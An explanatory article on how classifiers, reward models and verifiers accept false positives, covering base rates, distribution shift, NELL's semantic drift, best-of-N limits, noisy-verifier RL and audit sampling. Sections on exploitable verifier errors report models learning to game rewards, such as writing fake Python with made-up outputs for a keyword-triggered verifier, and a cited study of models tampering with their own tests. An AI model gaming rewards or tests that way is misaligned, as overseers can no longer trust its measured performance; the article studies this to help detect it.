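# Detecting when a classifier or reward model begins accepting out-of-distribution false positives

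## What a false positive is and how it depends on the inputs

Many machine-learning systems use a learned model's score to decide what to accept. The model may be a classifier that selects web pages for a language model's training data, a reward model that rewards a chatbot for good answers, or a learned verifier that checks whether a solution is correct. *Scoring model* here means any of these. A *false positive* is an item that the scoring model accepts but should have rejected.

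Every scoring model has some false positives, and its developers usually measure how many before they put it to use. They measure this on the *labelled distribution*, the range of inputs from which they drew their labelled training and test data. Inputs outside that range are *out-of-distribution*, and the measured accuracy may not hold for them. False positives can become more common on these inputs while the scores still look normal.

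Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe a document filter in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They had the language model Llama 3 rate 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5, then trained a small classifier on 410,000 of those ratings. They ran the classifier over 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) of web text and kept only the pages that scored 3 or more. The result was FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens.

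The other example is a reward model. Nobody can write a formula for a good chatbot answer, so developers collect comparisons in which a judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model learns from these choices to score any answer. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot, called the *policy*, to produce answers that score well.

### From a score to an acceptance

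The FineWeb-Edu filter accepts every page that scores at or above a *threshold* of 3. A higher threshold keeps out more bad pages but also loses more good ones. Penedo and colleagues tried several thresholds and chose 3 because it gave the best balance across their benchmarks.

How strict a threshold is depends on its unit as well as its number. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) simulates two rules for detecting sudden jumps in a price. The first accepts a two-minute move larger than 10 times the typical one-second fluctuation, and the second accepts a two-minute move larger than 3 times the typical two-minute fluctuation. The first rule is looser because a random price typically moves about eleven times as far in two minutes as in one second (the square root of 120), so its threshold is less than one typical two-minute fluctuation. It accepts 36 per cent of windows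 that contain only noise, while the second rule accepts 0.27 per cent.

Reward models mostly accept by ranking. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a judge prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

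If two answers have equal scores, the modelled probability that either is preferred is 50 per cent. If one leads by 2 points, its probability is 88 per cent. Training minimises the average of −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer) to make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible under the model.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. The two answers in a pair share a prompt, so the added constant can differ between prompts without affecting the fit. A score of 4 on a chemistry question therefore need not mean the same quality as a 4 on a poem. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration (whether stated confidence matches observed frequency) and its downstream behaviour, rather than treating the raw score as an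 absolute utility.

A developer may use a reward model to pick the highest-scoring answer from several samples, or to train a policy towards answers that score higher. Some answer always ranks first, so if all of them are bad, the top answer is a false positive even when the model ranked them correctly. Learned verifiers usually output a probability that a solution is correct, so developers can apply an ordinary threshold.

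### Precision and the base rate

Each item is truly good or truly bad, and the model accepts or rejects it. That gives four counts, known together as the confusion matrix, and four rates matter for what follows:

- The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of truly good items that the model accepts.
- The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of truly bad items that the model accepts.
- *Precision* is the share of accepted items that are truly good.
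- The *base rate* is the share of truly good items among everything that arrives.

People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of accepted items that are bad. The formula that connects them is

precision = TPR × base rate / (TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate))

Take a filter with a true-positive rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and send it 10,000 pages.

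| Base rate | TPR | FPR | Good pages accepted | Bad pages accepted | All accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 990 | 91% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 189 | 48% |
| 1% | 90% | 9.1% | 90 | 900 | 990 | 9% |

The model is the same in the top two rows, but good pages are rarer in the second, so precision falls from 91 to 48 per cent. In the bottom row the false-positive rate has risen as well, and the filter accepts exactly as many pages as in the top row. An engineer who monitored only the acceptance rate would see no difference between those two rows, even though nine in ten accepted pages are bad in the bottom one. The acceptance rate equals TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate), so it can't by itself determine the TPR, the FPR and the base rate. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) uses this identity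 to estimate base rates.

Huang and colleagues measured the effect on real data. Their "10" rule scanned stock-index futures for the price jumps that follow official economic announcements, and they used official release calendars to check which detections were real. On the US central bank's meeting dates, where every candidate was genuine, precision was 100 per cent. On first Fridays of the month, with a base rate of 82 per cent, it was 91 per cent. On business days 6 to 16 of each month, where about one candidate in ten was genuine, it was 18 per cent, with 487 of the 596 detections false. For this third set of dates, the formula gives 17.7 per cent when used with the right base rate, whereas averaging the first two precision figures would have given 95.5 per cent.

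This example covers only one detector on one financial instrument, and that detector is unusually prone to false positives. It still shows clearly how false positives depend on the inputs, because the detector had the same weakness all along. The central bank's calendar contained no bad candidates to accept, so testing on it could not measure the false-positive rate.

Plain accuracy can also hide differences in the false positive rate. On an evenly split test, a judge that accepts 98 per cent of successes and 18 per cent of failures scores 90 per cent, and so does one that accepts 82 per cent of successes and 2 per cent of failures. The second is far safer as a source of reward. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge whether an AI agent completed a task on a computer, gives about 90 per cent accuracy as the usual threshold for using a judge in training. The most accurate judge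 scored 89.7 per cent, but a different judge scored highest on balanced accuracy, which weights successes and failures equally.

### What can change in the inputs

*Distribution shift* is a change over time in the inputs, the base rate, or the relation between inputs and correct labels. Each kind of change affects the false-positive rate differently.

A change in the base rate alone does not affect the false-positive rate, because good and bad items each look the same as before and only their proportions differ. Tasche (2019), in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, notes that the true- and false-positive rates then stay fixed while precision changes, as in the top two rows of the table.

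Researchers have long disputed how often class proportions change without also changing the true-positive and false-positive rates. Webb and Ting argued that this rarely happens, and Fawcett and Flach (2005) replied to them. The answer depends largely on the direction of causation. A disease causes its symptoms, so an outbreak can add patients without changing the symptoms they show. A web page's text determines whether the page is educational, so a change in the base rate most likely means that different texts are arriving, which will usually change the false-positive rate too. The rates also change in medicine. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes how a test designed for screening the general population wrongly flags a larger share of healthy people when doctors use it on patients they already suspect of being ill.

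False positives most often increase because the inputs change while the standard for a good input stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives a simple example, in which a model learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then given cartoons. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) gives a more practical example, in which a system learns to detect COVID-19 from coughs that hospitals recorded in silent rooms and then has to work on phone recordings with background noise.

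The false-positive rate can rise this way even if the model accepts each kind of item at the same rate as before, because the overall rate is an average over all the bad items that arrive. Suppose the filter accepts 0.5 per cent of plain junk pages and half of the pages that are fluent nonsense in the style of an encyclopedia. If 99 per cent of bad pages are plain junk and 1 per cent are fluent nonsense, the overall false-positive rate is about 1 per cent. If fluent nonsense grows to 20 per cent of bad pages, the rate rises to 10.4 per cent, and at a base rate of 10 per cent, precision drops from 91 per cent to 49 per cent.

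Real filters have a similar weakness. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 random web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation and keep the information. They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar ones. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Of the pages that had originally scored 2 or lower, the three filters now accepted roughly 5 to 7 per cent at the usual threshold of 3. A change of format was enough to reverse these decisions, though the experiment treats each classifier's original score as correct, and the rewriting may have made some pages slightly more useful.

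The relation between inputs and labels can also change while the inputs stay the same, which is called concept shift. For example, an answer that names the head of government becomes wrong when an election replaces that person. A reward model that learned to favour the answer will keep accepting it, and each acceptance is then a false positive.

Finally, the new data may contain a kind of item that no one labelled. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) treats this as a change outside the usual three, and *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) formalises it as a class present in the new data but absent from the training data. A model that can only accept or reject cannot mark such an item as unfamiliar. If the new kind is bad but shares surface features with good items, the model may accept nearly all of it.

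### Why an ordinary test set misses the failure

Developers normally test a classifier on labelled data they have set aside. Penedo and colleagues held out 50,000 rated pages, on which their classifier reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and true-positive rate) of 82 per cent. All 460,000 rated pages came from a single snapshot of the web, but the filter then ran over 96 snapshots. The held-out score is a sound estimate for pages like those in the one snapshot, but it does not depend on what the other 95 contained.

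A rare weakness is also hard to detect in such a test. In the example of the fluent nonsense, a test set with 1,000 bad pages would contain about ten of the dangerous kind, and the filter would accept five, few enough to look like noise. If the dangerous kind did not exist when the developers collected their labels, the test set would contain no such pages.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model adds a small scoring layer to a language model, while an implicit one derives its score from the probabilities the language model assigns to the answer. On held-out maths pairs like those in training, the two kinds chose the better answer 97.1 and 97.2 per cent of the time. On maths pairs with a different surface wording, the explicit model scored 98.8 per cent and the implicit one 51.5, barely better than chance.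 Their similar scores on the first set did not predict this gap. When the subject matter changed, implicit models did as well as explicit ones or better, so explicit models are not safer in general.

Sometimes the test set differs from real inputs from the beginning. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, wanted to remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of Anthropic's models. They had no labelled documents, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless ones. The classifier that did best on these, with an F1 score of 0.96, was a large model working from written instructions. When they added it as a second stage behind a small trained classifier, the filtered training data produced a model that knew slightly more about such weapons, not less. Chen and colleagues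 suggest that real documents differ from the synthetic ones, though they also suspect that instructions capture the idea of harm poorly, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. (In their terms a "positive" is a harmful document. A harmful document that slips through is therefore a false negative for them, and a false positive when the word refers to what the filter lets in.)

The labels can also be wrong in the same direction as the model. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had people rate 100 pages by the criteria Llama had used for FineWeb-Edu, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower. The study used pages whose scores changed most when rewritten, so the gap may be smaller on other pages. A classifier that copies a lenient rater will look accurate on any test labeled by that rater.

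A reward model can depend on the labelled distribution even when there is no shortage of data. A theorem in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that unless people's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the best-fitting reward model depends on which answers the developers sampled for comparison. For example, preferences don't fit the formula if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. When preferences don't fit the formula, even unlimited comparisons of answers from an early version of the policy would yield a different reward model from comparisons of its later answers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that, during training, a policy gradually moves away from the data used to train the reward model.

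Looking only at what the model accepted does not help detect false positives without some outside source of truth. According to Mougan Navarro, a change in the inputs can be detected without labels, but a change in the relation between inputs and labels cannot, and estimating the loss in performance requires either labels or extra assumptions.

### False positives and false alarms

A *monitor* is any procedure that checks a scoring model and raises an alarm when the model seems to be failing. A *false alarm* is one raised while the model is still performing acceptably. Statisticians often call this a false positive, but that term is easily confused with the scoring model's own false positives. Monitors can also be slow to detect a failure, and *detection delay* is the time, or the number of labels, between the start of the failure and the alarm.

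The base-rate formula also applies to alarms. Suppose a monitor checks the filter once a day and warns on 90 per cent of the days when the filter is failing and 1 per cent of the days when it is working. If the filter fails on one day in a hundred, only 48 per cent of the warnings are correct. A more sensitive setting would detect failures sooner but raise more false alarms, and engineers who have investigated many false alarms tend to stop checking the warnings.

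## How retraining, selection and optimisation raise the share of false positives

In most of the examples so far, the inputs changed for reasons unrelated to the scoring model. But the model's scores often affect which inputs it receives next. Developers retrain it on items it accepted, use it to pick one answer from many, or train a policy to produce answers it accepts. Retraining is the mildest of these, because errors spread only to similar items. Selection searches a fixed set of answers for ones the model accepts, while policy training changes which answers are produced.

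### Retraining on accepted items

A developer with few labels can use the model to label more data. The model trains on a small labelled set, adds the new items it scores highest to that set, and trains again. If it accepts an item that doesn't belong to the category, it then trains on that item as a positive example and accepts more like it in the next round. Over many rounds the category can change, which researchers call semantic drift.

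In *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010) measured the decline in NELL, which collected facts from web pages. NELL started with 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays for which team. Each had 10 to 15 examples. Four components proposed new facts, and another program promoted a fact to a "belief" if one component gave it a probability above 0.9 or several components proposed it. The components then learned from the enlarged set of beliefs. NELL never withdrew a belief.

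NELL promoted 242,453 beliefs in 67 days. Human judges checked 100 random beliefs from each third of the run. The last column below is the error rate they found multiplied by the number of beliefs promoted.

| Rounds of learning | Beliefs promoted | Estimated precision | Wrong beliefs implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | about 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | about 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | about 32,700 |

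With a sample of 100, each estimate has a margin of error of roughly 6 to 10 points, so chance can't explain a fall from 90 to 57. The number of promotions hardly changed between the second and third periods, so tracking it would not have revealed the later decline.

One of NELL's errors shows how the drift worked. NELL had correctly classified cookies as baked goods. Because web pages also mention browser cookies, the component that learns text patterns learned to treat "X are enabled in" as a sign of a baked good, and used it to propose "persistent cookies". A second component, which classifies phrases by their form, had learned that those ending in "cookies" are usually baked goods, so it classified "persistent cookies" the same way. NELL's design relied on the components making mostly independent errors, but here both had learned from the same classification.

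The pattern component's confidence could not have exposed the problem. It assigned each candidate a probability of 1 − 0.5^c, where c is the number of learned patterns that matched. Four matches give a probability of 0.94, which is enough for promotion, even if all four patterns are bad.

Precision fell much more in some categories than in others. Judges found every sampled record label correct in all three periods. In card games, the worst category, precision fell from 40 to 20 to 0 per cent, on 25 samples per period, as NELL took in phrases from casino spam. Promotions in that category rose from 584 in the first period to 2,472 in the last.

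Carlson and colleagues say that precision declined overall because NELL found the easy facts first, leaving candidates that were harder to judge, and because its mistakes led it to make more mistakes. The first cause would have lowered precision even without retraining. The experiment doesn't separate the two, so the fall in precision from 90 to 57 per cent is an upper limit on the feedback loop's effect.

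NELL later improved with human help. In *Never-Ending Learning* (2015), Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues tested versions of it up to November 2014. By then, people had flagged 85,088 wrong beliefs, and precision on the ten most confident new predictions in each of 31 categories and relations had reached 85 per cent. This figure isn't comparable with the 57 per cent because it covers only NELL's most confident predictions. Some errors persisted. NELL was highly confident that phrases ending in "layer" named positions in sports teams, so it accepted "cloud layer" as one. Mitchell and colleagues note that a system of this kind can check only whether its beliefs are consistent with one another, and consistent beliefs can be wrong.

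### Picking the best of N samples

In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to a question and a scoring model picks the one to deliver, and neither model changes. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* a limit on how well best-of-N selection can work when the score is only accept or reject.

The limit follows from the precision formula. Let p be the base rate of correct answers, a the false-positive rate, and b the false-negative rate (the share of correct answers that the scoring model rejects). The acceptance rate is then

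q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

The chance that the scoring model rejects all N samples is (1 − q)^N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows. In every other case at least one sample passes. All accepted samples have the same score, so the choice among them is random, and the delivered answer is correct with a probability equal to the precision. For large N, accuracy therefore tends to

p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)

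With no false negatives this becomes p / (p + (1 − p)a), the ceiling in Agrawal and colleagues' theorem. The table gives the ceiling for a language model that is right 20 per cent of the time.

| False-positive rate | Ceiling with no false negatives | Ceiling if half of correct answers are rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 83% | 71% |
| 20% | 56% | 38% |

More samples can't raise accuracy above these figures, and accuracy levels off early. With a false-positive rate of 5 per cent and no false negatives, accuracy is 78 per cent with 10 samples and 83 per cent with 20.

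The theorem's companion result, that false negatives only slow selection down, holds in the top row, where the scoring model rejects every wrong answer. There, a model that accepts every correct answer needs 14 samples to reach 95 per cent accuracy, and one that rejects half of them needs 28. If there are any false positives, false negatives also lower the maximum accuracy, because they remove correct answers from the accepted pool and leave the wrong ones in it. A strict scoring model therefore helps only if it rejects mainly wrong answers.

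Selection also raises the share of false positives among the answers users receive. In the 5 per cent case, 4 per cent of the language model's raw answers are both wrong and acceptable to the scoring model, but the share among delivered answers approaches 17 per cent. The problem is worse on hard questions. If the language model is right only 2 per cent of the time on a question, selection can't raise accuracy on that question above 29 per cent, and an average over all questions won't show this.

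Most reward models give graded scores, so accuracy has no fixed ceiling. The highest of 1,000 scores is usually higher than the highest of 10, so increasing the number of sampled answers, N, works like raising the threshold. As N grows, accuracy keeps rising if correct answers fill the top of the score range, but eventually falls if a few bad answers score above every good one.

Agrawal and colleagues were mainly concerned with process reward models, which score each step of a solution. In PRM800K, a common training set for these models, 73 per cent of the labelled steps are correct, although only 14 per cent of the complete solutions are. They argue that this imbalance makes models lenient. One model they tested accepted 95 per cent of correct steps but also 69 per cent of incorrect ones. Another model in the same comparison was stricter, accepting 52 per cent of correct steps and 26 per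 cent of incorrect ones. Their method, PRISM, trains on pairs of one correct and one incorrect step at the same point in a solution. It cut the false-positive rate from 69 to 47 per cent, which is still high.

### Training a policy when errors are random

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a policy on tasks where a verifier can check the answer. In GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, the policy writes several answers to the same question and the verifier scores each 1 or 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and adjusts the policy to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. Because this calculation uses only the scores, it treats a false positive the same as a correct answer that also scored 1.

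How the share of false positives changes depends on the kind of error the verifier makes. The chance of a *random* error depends only on whether the answer is right. The chance of a *systematic* error depends on a feature of the question or the answer, such as a keyword. A policy can learn to write a keyword, but it can't learn which wrong answers will be accepted by chance. An *exploitable false positive* is one with a feature that the policy can learn to produce.

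Random errors weaken the training signal without reversing it. A correct answer earns an average reward of 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false-negative rate, and a wrong one earns an average of FPR. The difference is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

which statisticians call Youden's index. If the verifier accepts 20 per cent of wrong answers and rejects 30 per cent of correct ones, correct answers earn 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so J is 0.5 and the policy still gains by being right.

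Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the consequences for GRPO. In their simplest model, the share of wrong answers w changes over training time according to

dw/dt = −η × (J / σ) × w² × (1 − w)²

where η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, training has no direction, and if it is below zero, wrong answers take over. Within the range where learning works, noise affects how long training takes but not where it ends. At J = 0.5 the policy needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues then trained a small model on Python tasks while flipping rewards at random, and performance switched from improving to deteriorating at J = 0, as predicted.

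Real training runs stop, however, so slower learning can mean a lower final score. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, compare the final scores from those Python experiments. With a perfect verifier the model scored 20.8. At J = 0.3 it scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, so false positives lowered the score somewhat more even at the same J. Results for other models in the synthesis vary widely. One version of Qwen, a Chinese model family, still reached 72 per cent on a maths test when the rewards for 40 per cent of questions were flipped, compared with 76 per cent without noise. A version of Llama collapsed with only 30 per cent flipped, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicted slower learning.

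J has a bigger weakness as a guide, which is that it describes the verifier only on today's answers. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the error rates may drift during training, in which case the equation gives only the direction at that moment. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, working without reference answers, that accepted 32 per cent of wrong answers at first and 83 per cent as the model writing them got stronger. The rate rose because better models made mistakes that were harder to spot, even though no policy had trained against that verifier.

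### Training a policy when errors are exploitable

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested both kinds of error. They trained two models to add and subtract long decimals, a task where a program can check every answer exactly, using verifiers with deliberate errors. Some accepted a random share of wrong answers. Others accepted any answer close to the right one, or any response containing a chosen word. The table gives the percentage of new questions each model solved on a single try after training.

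| What the verifier wrongly accepted | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Nothing | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| A random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| A random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Models scored 3 to 6 points lower when the verifier randomly accepted half of all wrong answers. When the verifier had one bad keyword, they lost almost all ability to do the task and performed far worse than before training.

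The two keywords had different effects because models learned to answer differently with each one. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of a response and mostly went on to do the sum properly. Once they had learned to do this, the verifier accepted every response, right or wrong, so the models had nothing left to learn from and accuracy stalled. Models rewarded for "python" learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by a made-up output, and training then reinforced the habit of not doing the sum.

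Egashira and colleagues calculate a trigger's conditional advantage by scoring each response with the exact checker, comparing it with the other responses to the same question, and averaging the result over all responses that contain the trigger. A positive value means that responses with the trigger tend to be better than average. The outcome of training also depended on how often the trigger appeared beforehand. The triggers "reason step by" and "Let me verify" had almost identical negative conditional advantages. The first appeared in 12.8 per cent of initial responses, and training on it collapsed, with a final true reward of 0.02 out of 1. The second appeared in only 5.9 per cent. It faded away during training, and the model finished at 0.89, about as good as with a perfect verifier.

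The verifier's initial false-positive rate did not reliably indicate how much harm it would do. In one comparison, a verifier accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer, and a second version accepted them on only one side. The one-sided verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers at the start but did more harm, apparently because it trained the models to overshoot or undershoot.

These errors were planted in a single arithmetic task, so the results show what can happen more than how often it does. The keyword results held across three repeat runs and on a model with 32 billion parameters. Policies have also exploited flaws that nobody planted, as later sections describe.

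### How a rare exploit takes over: an illustration

A small calculation shows why the initial false-positive rate can be so uninformative. The numbers are invented. Suppose a policy produces three types of output:

- 30 per cent are correct, and the verifier accepts 80 per cent of them.
- 69.9 per cent are ordinary errors, and the verifier accepts 5 per cent of them.
- 0.1 per cent are exploits, wrong outputs with a feature the verifier likes, and it accepts 95 per cent of them.

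In this example, each training step multiplies each type's share by e raised to its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100 per cent. Rad and colleagues derive an update of this form for training that penalises large changes to the policy. Before rescaling, the multiplier is 2.23 for correct outputs, 1.05 for ordinary errors and 2.59 for exploits.

| Step | Correct | Ordinary errors | Exploits | Acceptance rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
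|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 28% | 5.1% | 87% |
| 6 | 96.7% | 2.5% | 0.8% | 78% | 27% | 99% |
| 10 | 98.4% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 80% | 88% | 98% |
| 20 | 93.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 81% | 95% | 93% |
| 38 | 50.1% | 0.0% | 49.9% | 87% | 95% | 46% |

In the first few steps, training removes the ordinary errors and precision rises from 87 to 99 per cent, but by step 38 it has fallen to 46 per cent. The acceptance rate, which is the training reward here, rises throughout, even though the share of correct outputs starts to fall at about step 9. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect, known as overoptimisation, for reward models in 2023.

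The initial false-positive rate of 5.1 per cent is no use as a warning, because ordinary errors account for nearly all of it. Without the exploits, the rate would be 5.0 per cent and precision would rise towards 100 per cent. The initial J is 0.75, well within the range where the theory of random errors predicts success.

The false-positive rate rises well before precision falls. By step 10 it has reached 88 per cent, while precision is still 98 per cent. But only 1.6 per cent of outputs are wrong at that point, so a random sample of 1,000 labelled outputs would contain about 16 wrong ones from which to estimate the rate.

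Exploits can become as common as correct outputs within a few dozen steps, even if they start out rare. At the start there are 300 correct outputs for every exploit, and the ratio of exploits to correct outputs grows by a factor of e^0.15, or 1.16, per step. The two are equally common after ln(300) / 0.15 = 38 steps. Exploits that started ten times rarer would need only 15 more steps.

This result depends on the gap between 95 and 80 per cent, though. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) point out in *Wrong the Same Way* that under an update like this one, two answers with the same reward keep the same odds relative to each other. If the verifier accepted exploits and correct outputs equally often, there would still be 300 correct outputs per exploit at step 38 and at step 1,000.

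### When false positives do not grow

In actual training, the share of false positives often grows less than the calculation suggests. A policy can't learn to exploit a type of output it never produces. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment on a model already trained to follow instructions, the model never wrote the word and learned as if the verifier were perfect. With 256 responses per step, as in their runs, a type of output with a 0.1 per cent share would appear only about once every four steps. A policy also needs consistent reward to learn an exploit. When the verifier accepted "python" responses only half the time, the models didn't exploit the word at all.

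*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence on errors that were not introduced deliberately. MBPP is a set of short programming tasks with about three tests per task, and some wrong programs pass them. An extended version has about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained one copy of a small coding model with the original tests as the verifier and another with the extended tests, keeping everything else the same, and fixed the main analyses in advance.

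The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on tasks held out from training, the model trained on the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained on the weak tests, and the data rule out a gap much above 0.75. The share of false positives stayed flat over 400 steps in two model families and fell in a third. The untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, and training seems to have preserved them without adding more. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded false positives from the main experiment and found that only about half were wrong code, so the extra tests also made mistakes. All the models were small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger model or a longer run might exploit the weak tests more.

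Li and colleagues suggest that whether an error spreads, as the keyword errors did and these did not, depends on how many questions share it. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication questions with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer per question. In some runs each question had its own accepted wrong answer, and in others all 64 had the same one, so the verifier's nominal false-positive rate was the same in both. Because a policy uses one set of parameters for all questions, accepting a wrong answer on one question pushes the policy towards that answer on every question, and rejecting it on one pushes the policy away from it.

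Wrong answers accepted on only one question fell from about 13 per cent of rewarded answers to 2.5 per cent. The share of a wrong answer accepted on all 64 questions showed no clear change. It ended at 16 per cent on average, with individual runs ranging from 2 to 56 per cent. With a learning rate three times higher, its share grew in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. When each question had its own copy of the model, the number of questions sharing an error no longer made a difference.

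This would fit the programming result, since a gap in one task's tests helps the model only on that task, whereas "python" worked on every sum. Li and colleagues present it as a hypothesis and have not tested it on a full-sized language model. They also compared two repairs to a verifier, each of which removed the same number of accepted wrong answers. Removing the wrong answer shared by all questions left the model up to 38 points more accurate than removing the scattered ones, a difference that counting the verifier's errors would have missed.

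Gupta and Joshi take a similar view in their review of the wider literature, arguing that whether a policy can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. They cite other cases where models didn't learn an available exploit. In one study, policies never exploited two of the eight biases planted in a judge. In another, only two of eight models learned to tamper with their own tests when they hadn't first seen examples of it. The evidence is lopsided, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model and most set it maths problems. Because error rates change as the policy changes, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the verifier's false positives and false negatives on the policy's own outputs at both the start and end of training.

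## Estimating precision from a labelled sample of accepted items

An error rate that developers measured before deployment, or at the start of training, goes out of date as the inputs change. The most direct remedy is an audit, in which people label a sample of what the scoring model has just accepted. It has four steps:

1. List every item the model accepted in a recent period, such as the past week.
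2. Pick items from the list at random, giving each the same chance.
3. Have people label them good or bad without seeing the score. Mixing in some rejected items stops the labellers from assuming that the model approved everything in front of them.
4. Divide the number of good items by the number labelled to get the estimated precision, and work out an interval around it.

Suppose labellers check 300 accepted pages and find 15 bad ones, so the estimated precision is 95 per cent. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is

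(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed precision, n is the number of labels and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. Here it runs from about 92 to 97 per cent. The simpler textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is similar in this case but breaks down when labellers find no bad pages at all. It then has zero width, as if 300 clean pages proved the filter perfect, while the Wilson interval runs from 98.7 to 100 per cent.

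A sample of this size can detect only large changes. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in precision from 95 to 90 per cent, auditors need about 430 labels from before the fall and 430 from after it. For a fall from 95 to 94.5 per cent, they need about 31,000 from each period. The interval's 5 per cent error rate applies to a single look at the data, so auditors who recompute the interval every day until it looks bad will raise false alarms more often than that.

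Small changes matter because a new kind of false positive usually starts out rare. If it makes up 0.5 per cent of acceptances, the chance that a sample of 300 contains none is 0.995^300, or 22 per cent. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes 598 labels. A sample that does contain the new kind will probably have only one or two examples among 15 or so ordinary mistakes, so the precision estimate will hardly change. Someone has to read the false positives to notice that one of them is unusual.

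### Sampling more where errors are likely

Auditors can also divide the same 300 labels unevenly. Suppose the model accepted 10,000 items, including 50 of the new kind, and each item has a novelty score, which measures how unlike the training data it is. The auditors label 100 of the 500 most novel items and 200 of the other 9,500. If half of the new kind are among the 500, the chance of missing all 50 drops from 22 per cent to below 1 per cent. If none are among the 500, the chance rises to about a third. Auditors can favour recent items or particular score bands in the same way.

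An uneven sample no longer resembles the accepted items as a whole, so the auditors must reweight it. Let π be an item's inclusion probability, the chance that the sampling plan picks it. The estimate is

bad share = (1/N) × the sum of 1/π over the bad items in the sample

where N is the number of accepted items, and precision is 1 minus the bad share. In the example, a bad item from the unfamiliar group had a 1 in 5 chance of selection and counts as 5 items, while one from the familiar group counts as 47.5. Every accepted item needs some chance of selection, because no weighting can make up for items that the plan never picks.

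*DiagramBank* (2026) includes an audit of this kind. Several image models had picked 57,100 diagrams from AI papers, and one person labelled 500 of them without seeing the models' outputs. By design, diagrams the models had been uncertain about made up a larger share of the sample than of the full set.

| How the models accepted the image | Accepted | Labelled | Truly diagrams | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
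| First tier, unanimous | 46,524 | 100 | 95 | 95.0% |
| First tier, majority | 3,645 | 75 | 62 | 82.7% |
| First tier, minority, confirmed by GPT-5.4 | 1,865 | 125 | 91 | 72.8% |
| Second tier, consensus, confirmed by GPT-5.4 | 5,066 | 200 | 194 | 97.0% |

The unweighted share of real diagrams is 442 out of 500, or 88.4 per cent. Weighting each row by the number of images accepted that way raises this to 93.7 per cent.

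However, the uneven sample made the overall figure less certain. The margin of error calculated from the counts is about 3.5 points either way, compared with about 2.1 for a simple random sample of 500, because the first row covers 81 per cent of the collection with only 100 labels. But the uneven sample included enough images from the third route to show that it is wrong more than a quarter of the time. A simple random sample would have included only about 16 images from that route.

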